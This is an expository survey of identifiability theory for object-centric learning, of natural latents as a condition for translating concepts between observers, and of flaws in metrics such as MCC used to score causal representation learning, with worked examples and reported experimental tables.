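People usually divide a scene into objects, such as a lamp or a chair, and ignore most other ways of grouping its parts. Object-centric learning tries to find such objects in images. An encoder turns an image into a set of slots, each a short list of numbers that should describe one object, and a decoder reconstructs the image from the slots. Since 2023, several theorems have established conditions under which an image can be divided into slots in only one way, apart from the order of the slots and the coordinates inside each one.

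### Slot Attention

Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, introduced the method on which much of the later work builds. A convolutional network first converts the image into feature vectors, one for each location. The slots start as random draws from a single Gaussian distribution, whose mean and spread the model learns. The algorithm then computes a score $M_{ij}$ for how well slot $j$ matches location $i$, and converts the scores into weights:

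$$\text{attn}_{ij}=\frac{e^{M_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{M_{il}}}.$$

The sum runs over the slots, so the weights at each location add up to 1. For example, two slots with scores of 2 and 0 at a location receive weights of 0.88 and 0.12, and one can gain weight there only if the other loses it. Each slot then takes a weighted average of the features, and a small recurrent network uses this average to update the slot. The procedure runs three times.

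The decoder produces a picture and a mask from each slot separately. The masks determine how much each slot's picture contributes to each pixel of the final image. Training minimizes the squared difference between this image and the original, so it needs no object labels.

Locatello and colleagues compared the masks with the true outlines of objects in computer-generated scenes, using a score that is 0 for a random grouping and 100 for a perfect one. Slot Attention scored 98.8 on CLEVR6, which shows up to six solid objects, 91.3 on a dataset of flat colored shapes and 99.5 on one of Tetris-like pieces. A network without the attention step scored 60.4, 60.3 and 25.1. Slot Attention's score on the Tetris-like pieces leaves out one of five training runs, in which the model divided the images into stripes. For each dataset, the researchers set the number of slots to one more than the largest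 number of objects in any image.

Good reconstruction alone cannot explain these results, because a sufficiently flexible network could reconstruct every picture perfectly with all the objects in one slot, or with half of each object in one slot and the other half in another.

### One object per pixel

Most earlier identifiability theorems relied on interventions, labels or assumptions about the distribution of the latent variables. Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, instead restrict how the latent variables produce the image. They require image generation to be compositional, meaning that each pixel depends on at most one object's variables. They also require it to be irreducible, meaning that however an object's pixels are split into two groups, the groups share information.

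To define sharing, let $J_S$ be the matrix of derivatives of the pixels in group $S$ with respect to the latent variables. Its rank is the number of independent ways in which small changes to those variables can alter the group. Two groups share information if

$$\operatorname{rank}(J_{S_1\cup S_2})<\operatorname{rank}(J_{S_1})+\operatorname{rank}(J_{S_2}).$$

Suppose both conditions hold, every combination of latent values is possible, and the image determines all of those values. Then, if the learner's encoder is invertible and its decoder is compositional, each learned slot is an invertible function of exactly one object's variables. Objects may be statistically dependent, which matters because seeing a coffee cup makes a table more likely even though they are separate objects.

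The proof depends on the learner having exactly as many latent numbers as the true description. Suppose a ball varies only in its horizontal position. A learner that puts the ball's left half in one slot and its right half in another must record the position in both slots, which leaves too few numbers for the rest of the scene.

Brady and colleagues trained 180 small networks on artificial data with two, three or five slots. The networks that combined accurate reconstruction with little overlap between slots recovered the true slots well. Slot Attention and two other models showed a similar trend on images of two to four simple shapes, but their slots also contained some information about other objects. Each slot in these models had 16 numbers to describe an object with only five true properties, so the proof did not strictly apply.

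The theorem fails for reflections and translucent objects because one pixel then depends on two objects. It also fails under occlusion, at the border where one object hides another. A decoder that treats all slots alike causes another problem, since swapping the contents of two slots leaves the picture unchanged.

### Gluing two blocks together

Suppose a fixed camera photographs a red block and a blue block that can slide along a shelf and never overlap in the picture. Their horizontal positions are $a$ and $b$, and their brightnesses are $c_1$ and $c_2$. The number of objects the rank test finds depends on what varies.

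| Dataset | What varies | Rank, red pixels | Rank, blue pixels | Rank, all pixels | Objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocks slide separately | $a,b$ | 1 | 1 | 2 | Two |
| Glued blocks slide together | $a$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | One |
| Glued blocks slide together and change brightness separately | $a,c_1,c_2$ | 2 | 2 | 3 | One |
| Blocks stay still and change brightness separately | $c_1,c_2$ | 1 | 1 | 2 | Two |

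When the blocks slide separately, the ranks add up, so the red and blue pixels share no information and belong in different slots. If someone glues the blocks together with their centers 3 centimeters apart, $b=a+3$ in every picture. One number now determines both positions, so the blocks count as a single object. Yet any picture of the glued blocks could also have appeared in the first dataset, so a single image is not enough to determine how many objects it shows.

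The blocks remain one object if their brightnesses vary separately, because they still share a position. If they also never move, nothing links them, and they become separate objects. By the same reasoning, in video from a fixed camera pointed at an apartment building at night, each window that lights up separately would be its own object. The wall never changes, so it would not belong to any of them.

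People count glued objects less consistently. Few would count a chair as five objects because its four legs are glued to the seat, but a child who wants the red block back from a glued pair will still count two blocks. The child is thinking about what would happen if someone pulled the blocks apart, and the glued dataset has no pictures of that.

The theorem's result depends on which pictures are possible, not on how common they are. If the blocks slide separately in one picture in 1,000, they count as two objects under the theorem. A network that treated them as one would still draw 99.9 percent of the pictures correctly, so ordinary training would do little to make it separate them.

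### Images that add up

Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, allow several objects to affect the same pixel as long as their contributions add:

$$f(z)=\sum_{B} f^{(B)}(z_B).$$

Each $z_B$ is the block of latent variables for one object. If the true image generation and the learned decoder both have this form and reconstruction is exact, the learner recovers the blocks up to their order and an invertible transformation of each. The theorem also requires that the possible latent values form a connected region and that the objects' images depend on their variables nonlinearly enough. If the dependence were linear, the learner could mix the blocks without changing any image.

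An additive decoder can also produce combinations absent from its training images. In one experiment, two balls moved up and down, but no training image showed both in the top half. The additive decoder could produce images with both balls there, but an ordinary decoder could not. The table shows how well the learned variables matched the true positions, with 100 as a perfect score.

| Test | Ordinary decoder | Additive decoder |
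| --- | --- | --- |
| Vertical motion, familiar combinations | 70.6 | 91.5 |
| Vertical motion, new combinations | 73.7 | 89.5 |
| Motion in two directions, independent positions | 53.9 | 92.2 |
| Motion in two directions, dependent positions | 78.1 | 99.9 |

Both decoders reconstructed the training images well, so accurate reconstruction was not enough to separate the balls. In the tests with motion in two directions, Lachapelle and colleagues removed every image in which one ball hid part of the other, because additive decoders cannot represent occlusion. If a ball with brightness 0.5 passes in front of a ball with brightness 0.8, the pixels where they overlap should have brightness 0.5, but adding the two gives 1.3.

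Lachapelle and colleagues also specify in advance how the latent variables divide into blocks. They say the best level of detail depends on the application, and they leave open whether a model could learn the division from data. Someone would therefore have to tell the model that the glued blocks were one object.

### Interaction asymmetry

The front and back halves of a car must move together for it to remain a car, but the whole car can move without changing the street. In *Interaction Asymmetry*, Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024) generalize this observation into the principle that parts of the same object interact in more complex ways than separate objects do. They measure complexity by the derivatives of each pixel $f$ with respect to the latent variables.

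| Order of interaction | Condition on variables $z_i$ and $z_j$ of separate objects | Example that meets this condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | No pixel responds to both at once | Two blocks side by side |
| 1 | $\partial^2 f/\partial z_i\,\partial z_j=0$ | Two overlapping spotlights whose brightnesses add |
| 2 | All third derivatives involving both are zero | Lamp brightness multiplied by how reflective a surface is |

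The principle also requires that, if separate objects interact at order $n$ or below, no single object can be split into two parts that interact at order $n$ or below. Brady and colleagues prove that the division into objects is then unique for $n=0$, 1 and 2, under some further technical conditions, and they conjecture that this extends to higher orders. Order 0 gives the 2023 theorem about one object per pixel, and order 1 covers the additive case. Under the same limits on interaction, a model that separates the objects it has seen also handles new combinations of them. Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*, had already proved a result of this kind for autoencoders with restricted decoders.

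Order 2 allows some effects of lighting but generally not occlusion. If an object at position $a$ covers a fraction $m(a)$ of a pixel, an object behind it at position $b$ contributes $(1-m(a))\,g(b)$. This is a product of two curves, and its third derivatives are generally not zero. Very simple objects can also fall short of the minimum for order 2. For example, a lamp that varies only in brightness changes each pixel's value linearly. Brady and colleagues have similar doubts about attributes such as horizontal position, and they don't know how to apply the principle to abstract concepts such as "democracy".

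*Mechanistic Independence* (2025) compares several such conditions. Shadows, reflections and partial occlusion violate the rule of one object per pixel and generally violate additivity too. Another condition allows objects to share pixels, but it fails if one object's variable affects every pixel that another's affects, and others besides. This happens when an object is visible only in a reflection, and it would also happen with a lamp that lights the whole room.

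To test the principle, Brady and colleagues trained a transformer with two penalties, one for using more latent capacity than necessary and one for letting several slots influence the same pixel. For each dataset, the first score in the table measures how well the slots match the true objects, and the second measures how completely each pixel depends on a single slot.

| Model | Simple shapes | CLEVR6 |
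| --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer, no penalties | 80.5 / 57.0 | 92.7 / 54.8 |
| Interaction penalty only | 82.8 / 73.8 | 79.2 / 51.6 |
| Capacity penalty only | 92.6 / 92.8 | 96.6 / 80.3 |
| Both penalties | 93.6 / 95.0 | 96.5 / 83.8 |
| Slot Attention, decoding each slot separately | 89.2 / 91.4 | 97.0 / 95.3 |

The capacity penalty accounts for most of the improvement, and the interaction penalty on its own made the grouping worse on CLEVR6. The experiment therefore supports limiting capacity more strongly than the new principle, although the capacity penalty sometimes reduced interaction as well. Slot Attention had a high separation score on CLEVR6 but failed to draw reflections between objects, which the transformer with both penalties could draw.

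### Have segmentation models solved the problem?

Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, argue that models trained to outline objects have largely achieved the field's original goal. They tested two such models, HQES and Segment Anything (SAM), on synthetic scenes of 11 to 23 realistic objects. On a measure of how closely masks fit the objects, HQES scored 63.8 and SAM 69.7. The best slot-based method scored 29.9, even though it was the only one of the three trained on images from the same dataset.

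Rubinstein and colleagues then used the masks to remove backgrounds before classifying images. On a bird dataset where the background often suggests the wrong answer, accuracy on the hardest group of images rose from 83.6 to 96.0 percent with HQES masks, and to 92.1 percent with masks from the slot-based method. But both results depended on using the correct label to choose which mask to classify. Without the label, accuracy with HQES masks was only 86.8 percent. They acknowledge that choosing the relevant object remains difficult, and they see little evidence so far that object-centric methods help to identify causal mechanisms.

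One response is that outlining objects is not enough. In *Scene-Agnostic Object-Centric Representation Learning for 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2026), masks from the newer SAM2 separated foreground objects more cleanly than the paper's own method did. But SAM2 did not identify the same object across scenes, and it missed objects absent from the first view unless someone prompted it again.

Slots may also make learning more efficient. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) tested models on questions about unfamiliar combinations of object properties. Slots built on large pretrained vision models did better than those models' ordinary features when the amount of data, its variety or computing power was limited. The ordinary features matched or outperformed slots only in easier settings with plenty of all three.

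Another reason to continue is scientific. Brady and colleagues point out that many animals separate objects without masks or language, so it must be possible to learn this from raw experience. Rubinstein and colleagues reply that even infants can use motion and depth, so researchers need not limit themselves to unlabeled still images.

The success of segmentation models is weak evidence that a scene can be divided into objects in only one way. These models learn from example masks, which already specify whether a chair is one object or five. According to *unMORE* (2025), methods that use pretrained features without such masks usually make the mistake of merging two nearby chairs into one object.

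### People, hands and families

Even a unique division into objects may not give the units people care about. Suppose a person in a video moves only one arm. The shoulder angle affects both the arm and the hand, while the wrist angle affects only the hand. The arm's pixels have rank 1, the hand's have rank 2, and together they have rank 2 instead of 3. The rank test therefore treats the hand as part of the person. This is usually right, but a pianist with an injured hand may care about the hand itself. Brady and colleagues (2023) leave hierarchies of parts and wholes for future work.

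A family is harder to learn as a single unit because its members can move separately. They therefore belong in separate slots, and the conditions of all three theorems rule out a single slot for the whole family. A learner could combine the slots afterwards, but photographs often don't show who is related to whom, so someone would have to supply that information or show the learner other kinds of data.

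A slot for one person also mixes everything visible about them. *LinSlot* (2026) gives conditions under which a learner can separate the attributes inside slots, once the slots are fixed. These attributes could include whether the person is smiling, though a smile doesn't prove that they are happy.

People also care which individual is which. If identical twins swap places between two photographs, the images may be the same, but the twins' parents will not regard them as interchangeable. Slot Attention processes single images and assigns slots in random order, so it cannot keep track of the twins. *Rethinking Temporal Consistency in Video Object-Centric Learning* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes keeping each object in the same slot as the hard part of working with video. *iSEE* (2026) calls occlusion an open problem and cites an earlier model whose slots sometimes switched to different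 objects in longer videos.

Perfect tracking would solve the problem of the twins, but not every question about identity. Even if a camera followed a woman with advanced dementia without interruption, her family could still disagree about whether she was the person whose earlier wishes should govern her care.

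## When two observers' latent variables must translate

The theorems about objects compare a learner's variables with the ones that generated the images. Two observers without access to those true variables may still want to know whether they mean the same thing. In an example from *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice explains a list of numbers as rolls of a biased die, while Bob predicts them with a big, complicated neural network. They would offer the same odds on any bet about the next number, but Bob's network may contain nothing that obviously corresponds to the die's bias.

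According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, many different minds in the same environment will come to use roughly the same concepts. *A Visual Guide to Natural Latents* appeals to the intuition that anyone given a mixture of sunflowers and tulips would see two kinds of thing, even without knowing much botany. Wentworth and Lorell add that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before hearing the word. This is good evidence about people but weaker evidence about minds in general, since all babies have human brains. Natural latents are an attempt to replace such intuitions with a condition that guarantees translation.

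### Mediation and redundancy

Suppose that Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to the observables, and that they agree on how to split them into two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each explains the observables with a latent variable, $\Lambda^A$ for Alice and $\Lambda^B$ for Bob. Both latents must satisfy mediation, which means that the parts are independent once the latent is known:

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda).$$

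A latent satisfies redundancy if each part alone determines it, so that $\Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. A natural latent satisfies both conditions.

For example, suppose two newspapers print the result $S$ of the same fair coin toss, and each adds an unrelated local story. The result $S$ is a natural latent, because readers can learn it from either paper and the papers have nothing else in common. The result together with the first paper's story also mediates, but it isn't redundant, because readers can't learn that story from the second paper. A constant is trivially redundant, but it doesn't mediate, because it doesn't account for the result the papers share.

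Wentworth and Lorell's first theorem is that any mediator determines every redundant variable. If $\Lambda$ is a mediator and $\Lambda'$ is a redundant variable, then fixing the value of $\Lambda$ makes the two parts $X_1$ and $X_2$ independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too. But both equal $\Lambda'$, so they always match, which independent variables can do only if neither varies. Each value of $\Lambda$ therefore allows only one value of $\Lambda'$, which makes $\Lambda'$ a function of $\Lambda$.

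The second theorem states when Alice can be sure of translation. If her latent mediates, then it is a function of Bob's latent, whichever mediator he uses, if and only if her latent is natural. The "if" part follows from the first theorem. For the "only if" part, Bob could use $X_1$ as his latent, since fixing $X_1$ leaves nothing in it to correlate with $X_2$. He could also use $X_2$. So if Alice's latent is a function of every mediator, it is a function of $X_1$ alone and of $X_2$ alone, which is redundancy.

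The guarantee only covers translation from Bob's latent to Alice's. If Bob's latent is the full text of the first newspaper, he can work out $S$, but Alice cannot work out the text from $S$. When both latents are natural, each is a function of the other, so they differ only in their labels. The guarantee also has to hold for every Bob. A particular Bob may use a latent that translates even though it isn't natural, for instance because he and Alice learned the same theory at school.

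### Copies with errors

Now suppose that each newspaper independently misprints the result 10 percent of the time, and leave out the local stories. $S$ still mediates perfectly, but a reader of one paper remains unsure of it by

$$H(S\mid X_1)=-0.9\log_2 0.9-0.1\log_2 0.1\approx0.469\text{ bits}.$$

The other obvious candidates have different faults.

| Latent | Shared information left unexplained | Uncertainty after reading paper 1 | Uncertainty after reading paper 2 |
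| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True result $S$ | 0 | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| Result printed in paper 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.680 |
| A constant | 0.320 | 0 | 0 |

The theorems tolerate small errors. If mediation fails by $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ bits and redundancy by at most $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits for each part, the mediator determines the redundant variable to within $\epsilon_{\text{med}}+2\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits. For $S$ the bound is 0.938 bits, which is almost worthless because $S$ holds only one bit. If Bob's latent is the result printed in paper 1, he will in fact be wrong about $S$ one time in ten.

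If each paper contained five independent reports with the same error rate, a reader's uncertainty about $S$ would fall to 0.043 bits.

Exact natural latents are very rare. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026) connects them to work in information theory by Gács and Körner in 1973 and Wyner in 1975. An exactly redundant variable can be computed from the first variable by a function $f_1$ and from the second by a function $f_2$, and the two results must always agree. If heads in the first variable can occur with either heads or tails in the second, then $f_1(\text{heads})$ must equal both $f_2(\text{heads})$ and $f_2(\text{tails})$. When every combination is possible, any exactly redundant variable must therefore be constant. In the essay's example, noise replaces a copied bit with a fresh coin toss 1 percent of the time. The two variables still share 0.955 bits of information,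 but no informative variable can be computed exactly from each.

### Coins and gases

Wentworth and Lorell work through an approximate case. Carol flips a coin 1,000 times and takes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The coin's bias is initially equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Given the second batch, the median of the first is uncertain by only 0.058 bits on average, and nearly all of that uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair. The bias is an exact mediator between the batches, so the theorem guarantees that it determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. Tracking the two redundancy errors separately lowers this bound to 0.058 bits.

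The median is not a natural latent, however. Batches of flips from a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time and from one that lands heads 90 percent of the time will almost always have the same median, but two batches from the same coin have much more in common than their median. They share about 3.9 bits of information, and the median accounts for only about 0.9 of them. The coin's bias accounts for all 3.9 bits, but no finite batch reveals it exactly.

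Wentworth and Lorell argue that the temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately natural. Any moderately sized chunk of the gas gives a precise estimate of the temperature, which satisfies approximate redundancy. A cubic micrometer of air contains about 25 million molecules, and their speeds alone determine the temperature to within about 0.05 degrees. The rest of the microstate matters little because, as Wentworth (2025) explains in *The Plan*, every collision multiplies any uncertainty about the molecules' velocities. An observer therefore soon loses all useful information except conserved quantities, such as the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box. The same would be true for an alien or a superintelligence. Chunks that are far enough apart are therefore approximately independent given the temperature, which satisfies mediation.

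The argument is persuasive because it depends on the gas and very little on the observer. But, like the mutual-information method in physics, it works only if the temperature is not already known. Wentworth acknowledges that natural latents may show which variables belong in a gas law without showing what the law is.

### How small can the errors be?

The coin's bias shows a general conflict between the two conditions. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) measures redundancy errors by how much one part adds to what the other already reveals about the latent. For any distribution, these errors satisfy

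$$I(\Lambda;X_2\mid X_1)+I(\Lambda;X_1\mid X_2)=I(\Lambda;X_1,X_2)-I(X_1;X_2)+I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda).$$

The last term is the mediation error. If it is zero, the redundancy errors add up to the information the latent carries about the two parts minus the information the parts share. In the misprint example, $S$ carries 0.742 bits about the papers, which share 0.320 bits, so the errors total 0.422 bits, or 0.211 for each paper. The 0.211 is less than 0.469 because it excludes the uncertainty about $S$ that remains after reading both papers.

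For a coin or die of unknown bias, the error stays near half a bit however long the runs are. A second run of equal length doubles the sample and halves the variance of the estimate, a gain of $\tfrac12\log_2 2=0.5$ bits. The error has the same lower limit for two almost identical Gaussian measurements if the latent must explain all of their correlation. If the latent can leave some correlation unexplained, the larger of the two errors falls to about a fifth of a bit, but no lower.

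An error of half a bit ruins a one-bit variable such as $S$, but it matters much less for a temperature known to within 0.05 degrees over a 50-degree range, which carries roughly 10 bits. Approximate natural latents therefore work best for quantities that both parts record in fine detail.

This way of measuring redundancy has a drawback. Attaching a private coin toss to a natural latent changes none of the errors, even though Bob cannot recover the toss. In *Redux*, Lorell (2026) proved with the help of language models that such noise can always be removed when there are two parts. If any latent is approximately natural in this looser sense, some function of the observables is approximately natural in the strict sense, with a total error at most 1,771 times as large. Lorell and Wentworth thought in 2025 that they could prove this with a factor of 9, until Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood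 found a flaw.

Other researchers soon lowered the factor to 96 and found that it cannot be below about 1.95. Even with a factor of 96, the original errors must total no more than about 0.01 bits for the theorem to guarantee a total under one bit. The result answers the question in principle but is too weak for most practical cases.

### What the observers must already share

Alice and Bob have to agree on the parts as well as on the predictions. Suppose a photograph shows a hat, a scarf and two gloves. The gloves are always the same color, and the colors are otherwise unrelated. If one part is the left glove and the hat, and the other is the right glove and the scarf, the color of the gloves is a natural latent. But if someone puts both gloves in one part because they form a pair, and the hat and scarf in the other, the parts share no information, so the only natural latent is a constant.

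Two observers' latent variables may fail to translate even when their predictions nearly agree. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), one agent is almost certain that a channel copies a million-bit message perfectly, and the other is almost certain that the output is unrelated to the input. Each gives the other's view a probability of $2^{-50}$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions is therefore only roughly 50 bits, which is tiny compared with the million bits in the message. But the whole message is a natural latent for the first agent, and a constant is a natural latent for the second, each with errors of about a billionth of a bit.

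This example rules out the hoped-for theorem that a small divergence guarantees similar latents. It is less worrying as a description of two observers who nearly agree, because a single transmission would show that one of them is wrong. A commenter on the essay points out that a short paper reporting a decisive experiment can properly change how scientists divide up a whole subject, and suggests a distance measure that accounts for interventions. The essay also describes a partial fix, which builds a latent by resampling each part given the others. This bounds the mismatch, but the bound gets worse as the number of parts grows.

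Even perfect agreement about observations doesn't settle what causes what. Suppose two barometers in the same town are always accurate. Air pressure is a natural latent for the pair of readings, and so is the first barometer's reading, because each is a function of the other. By the theorem, Alice's "pressure" and Bob's "first reading" translate perfectly. But changing the pressure moves both needles, while forcing the first needle down doesn't move the second. Alice and Bob would also need to agree about the effects of interventions to safely act on each other's words.

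### From gases to honesty

Examples closer to human values may be scarce partly because few people work on the subject. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates the equivalent of one to 10 full-time researchers. *A Test Suite for Concepts* proposes a graded set of test cases for later work, starting with balls in general, a particular ball called Bluey, oranges and an enclosed gas, then moving to dogs in general and a dog named Fido, and ending with monogamy and consciousness. The essay does not construct latents for these cases.

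Readers' comments on it show where translation is likely to be difficult. One reader points out that rocking chairs, stools and airplane seats have little in common physically except that one person can sit on them, so "chair" may be natural only for creatures with bodies like ours. Another asks whether honesty makes sense outside communication between rough equals. People who set poisoned bait for ants deceive them, but few would call those people dishonest. A commenter on *The Plan* similarly suggests that love, humor and probably consciousness may be natural concepts for humans but less so for a mind with a different architecture.

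Some things people value depend on two parts jointly. A commenter on an earlier essay by Wentworth and Lorell asked how the theory would handle such information. Suppose that whether Ann likes Ben is independent of whether Ben likes Ann, and that each keeps an honest diary. Together, the diaries show whether the affection is mutual. But if Ann likes Ben, her diary alone doesn't show whether he likes her, and since the diaries share no information, they have no natural latent except a constant.

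### Moods and private experiences

A person's mood could come close to being a natural latent. Suppose it is good on half of all days, and two friends each judge it correctly 90 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, this case has the same structure as the misprint example, and five independent signs of the mood for each friend would leave very little doubt.

But people hide their feelings from everyone at once. Suppose instead that the person's expression is misleading on one day in ten and that both friends see the same expression. The expression is now an exact natural latent. The mood fails both redundancy and mediation by 0.469 bits. It fails mediation because someone who knew the mood could still learn from one friend what the other saw. Adding more friends who see the same expression wouldn't help. Alice and Bob would be guaranteed a translation for "looks happy" but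 not for "is happy".

An experience that nobody else can detect is harder still. If a woman enjoys a daydream and neither mentions it nor shows any sign of it, it fails redundancy when the two parts are the woman and everything else. It might satisfy redundancy under a different split, such as between several regions of her brain that record it, or between the daydream and her memory of it an hour later. The theorem would then let Alice and Bob translate the recorded pattern, provided they made the same predictions about those brain regions or memories. If Bob accepted every recording but doubted that she had felt anything, he and Alice would still agree on all the observables, so the theorem could not settle their dispute.

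## Experiments scored against known variables

A theorem about latent variables is useful in practice only if its assumptions hold and the algorithm finds the solution that the proof describes. To test this, researchers usually generate data from variables they have chosen, called ground-truth factors. They then give a method only the data and score how closely the variables it learns match the factors.

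One common test uses pictures of a pendulum. *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* (2025) explains that the pendulum's angle and the position of a light determine the length and position of a shadow. Researchers score a method's output against these four quantities.

### Three common scores

The learned variables are often called codes. The mean correlation coefficient, or MCC, pairs each factor with a different code, choosing the pairing that makes the correlations as strong as possible, and then averages them:

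$$\text{MCC}=\frac1d\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left|\operatorname{corr}(Z_i,\hat Z_{\pi(i)})\right|.$$

Here $Z_1,\dots,Z_d$ are the factors, $\hat Z$ the codes and $\pi$ the pairing. A score of 1 means every factor has a code that tracks it perfectly.

The coefficient of determination, $R^2$, measures how much of a factor's variance a model can predict from all the codes together:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\operatorname{Var}(Z_i-\text{prediction})}{\operatorname{Var}(Z_i)}.$$

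DCI disentanglement also starts by predicting the factors from the codes, but it measures whether each code matters for only one factor. Let $p_i$ list the shares of code $i$'s importance that go to each factor. The code's score is

$$D_i=1-\frac{H(p_i)}{\log d},$$

where $H$ is entropy. A code that helps to predict only one factor scores 1, and a code that helps equally with all of them scores 0. The overall score is an average that gives important codes more weight.

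In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 conference papers on causal representation learning and nonlinear ICA from 2020 to 2025. MCC was the main score in 25 of them, $R^2$ in nine and DCI in two. *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* (2026) still uses MCC for single variables and $R^2$ for blocks.

### A near-perfect score for mixed variables

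Let $z_1$ be the temperature inside an unheated shed and $z_2$ the temperature outdoors. Both have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Suppose a method learns the codes

$$c_1=z_1+0.5z_2,\qquad c_2=0.5z_1+z_2.$$

Both codes mix the two temperatures. But the correlation between $z_1$ and $c_1$ is

$$\frac{1+0.5\times0.9}{\sqrt{1+0.25+2\times0.5\times0.9}}\approx0.989,$$

and the correlation between $z_2$ and $c_2$ is the same, so the MCC is also 0.989.

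The error becomes obvious when someone puts a heater in the shed. If the heater raises $z_1$ by 1 and the weather stays the same, $c_2$ rises by 0.5. Anyone who took $c_2$ for the outdoor temperature would conclude that the weather had warmed.

The other two scores differ widely for these codes. $R^2$ is exactly 1, because $z_1=(4c_1-2c_2)/3$ and a similar formula gives $z_2$. With a linear predictive model and coefficient sizes as importances, DCI disentanglement is only 0.08, because a third of each code's importance goes to the wrong factor. Which score to use depends on the equivalence class that the theorem allows. $R^2$ is suitable if any linear mixture of the factors is acceptable, but it can't show whether a method has separated them.

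If the two temperatures were independent, the MCC would be 0.894. Joshi and colleagues prove that for codes of this form the MCC approaches 1 as the correlation between the factors approaches 1 or −1. In the shed example, the MCC is at least 0.866 at every correlation.

### Lost variables and random codes

Joshi and colleagues built their codes directly from the factors instead of training a network, so any misleading score came from the metric. In one test, they discarded nine of ten independent factors and kept a rescaled copy of the tenth. The MCC was a perfect 1 because their version averaged over matched pairs only, while $R^2$ was about 0.1. Dividing the sum of correlations by the full number of factors, as in the formula above, would also give an MCC of 0.1, so this flaw is easy to fix. Their results for DCI disentanglement conflict. They prove that the score stays perfect with unlimited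 data, but in the experiment it fell steadily as they removed factors.

Leaving out a factor loses no information if the remaining factors determine it, so $R^2$ and DCI should stay near 1. They did when the missing factor was the cube of another. When it depended jointly on two others, the scores fell because the predictive models failed to learn the relationship.

Extra codes cause different problems. A method might represent an angle by its sine and cosine, which determine the angle only together. MCC gave such codes about 0.85, and only about 0.65 when each factor was spread over ten codes. DCI handled these cases well. But for codes that mixed all the factors, its score rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of codes increased from 1.5 to 10 per factor.

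MCC can also be high for pure noise, because when there are many codes, some will match a factor by chance. With $m$ random codes and $n$ samples, the expected score is at least roughly $\sqrt{2\log m/n}$ when the codes greatly outnumber the factors. For 300 samples and 4,096 codes (the width of one layer in some language models), this lower bound is about 0.24. In tests with two samples per code, noise scored as high as 0.83.

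Joshi and colleagues advise against trusting MCC with fewer than ten samples per code. For large networks this is stricter than their formula requires, since the expected score grows only with the logarithm of the number of codes. They also recommend reporting the score of random codes alongside the real one, which takes little extra work and would catch the problem at any size.

### A circuit with several right answers

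Even a flawless metric would need the right answer key. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a current flowing through a resistor. Four quantities affect the instruments: ambient temperature $T$, resistance $R$, current $I$ and voltage $V$. Two laws connect them:

$$R=R_0\left(1+\alpha(T-T_0)\right),\qquad V=IR.$$

Here $R_0$ is the resistance at a reference temperature $T_0$, and $\alpha$ describes how strongly resistance depends on temperature. Only two of the four quantities can vary freely. As long as some current is flowing, any two of temperature, resistance, current and voltage determine the other two, except temperature and resistance, which carry the same information. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the right level of description depends on the task and can't be determined from the learned representation.

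Suppose the known variables are temperature and current, and a method reports resistance and voltage. Let resistance and current vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 30 percent of its mean. Resistance correlates perfectly with temperature, but the correlation between voltage and current is only 0.69, so the MCC is 0.85. The method has lost no information and has found two standard electrical quantities, yet it scores well below the mixed temperatures in the shed example.

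Causation doesn't settle which pair is correct, because the natural pair of independent causes depends on the equipment, as it did with the two showers. Heating the resistor changes the voltage if the power supply holds the current steady, and changes the current if the power supply holds the voltage steady.

### Agreement with the designers

A test of this kind is partly circular because it measures whether a method agrees with its designers, so a method that finds another valid description scores lower. The designers have often also arranged the data to suit the method. For the pendulum test, *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* reports adding Gaussian noise to the shadow variables so that the data fit the method's additive noise assumption. Zhang and colleagues recovered a causal graph that matched the one behind their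 own rendered images, and Chalupka's algorithm similarly found the horizontal bar that the researchers had built into GRATING.

An identifiability theorem describes the best solution given unlimited data, but a real algorithm might never reach that solution. Recovering the factors from a finite dataset shows that the search can work when the theorem's assumptions hold, though it provides almost no evidence that they hold anywhere else.

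### A real light tunnel

Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tried to avoid part of this circularity with a physical device. The device is a small tunnel with a light source at one end, and the source's red, green and blue brightness can be adjusted. The light passes through two polarizing filters on rotating frames and reaches a camera. Other sensors measure the light's intensity at several points, the current the source draws and the angles of the filters.

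The five inputs, three brightnesses and two angles, are the ground truth. Software set them, so the researchers could impose whatever causal relations a method assumed. Only the mixing function was outside their control. They also built a noise-free simulator that produced artificial images and sensor readings from the same inputs.

They tested one method from each of three families.

| Method | Extra information | Real data | Simulated data |
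| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contrastive | A separate dataset for an intervention on each input | MCC 0.285 | MCC 0.891 |
| Multiview | Several sets of measurements taken together | Found the colors but not the angles | Much the same |
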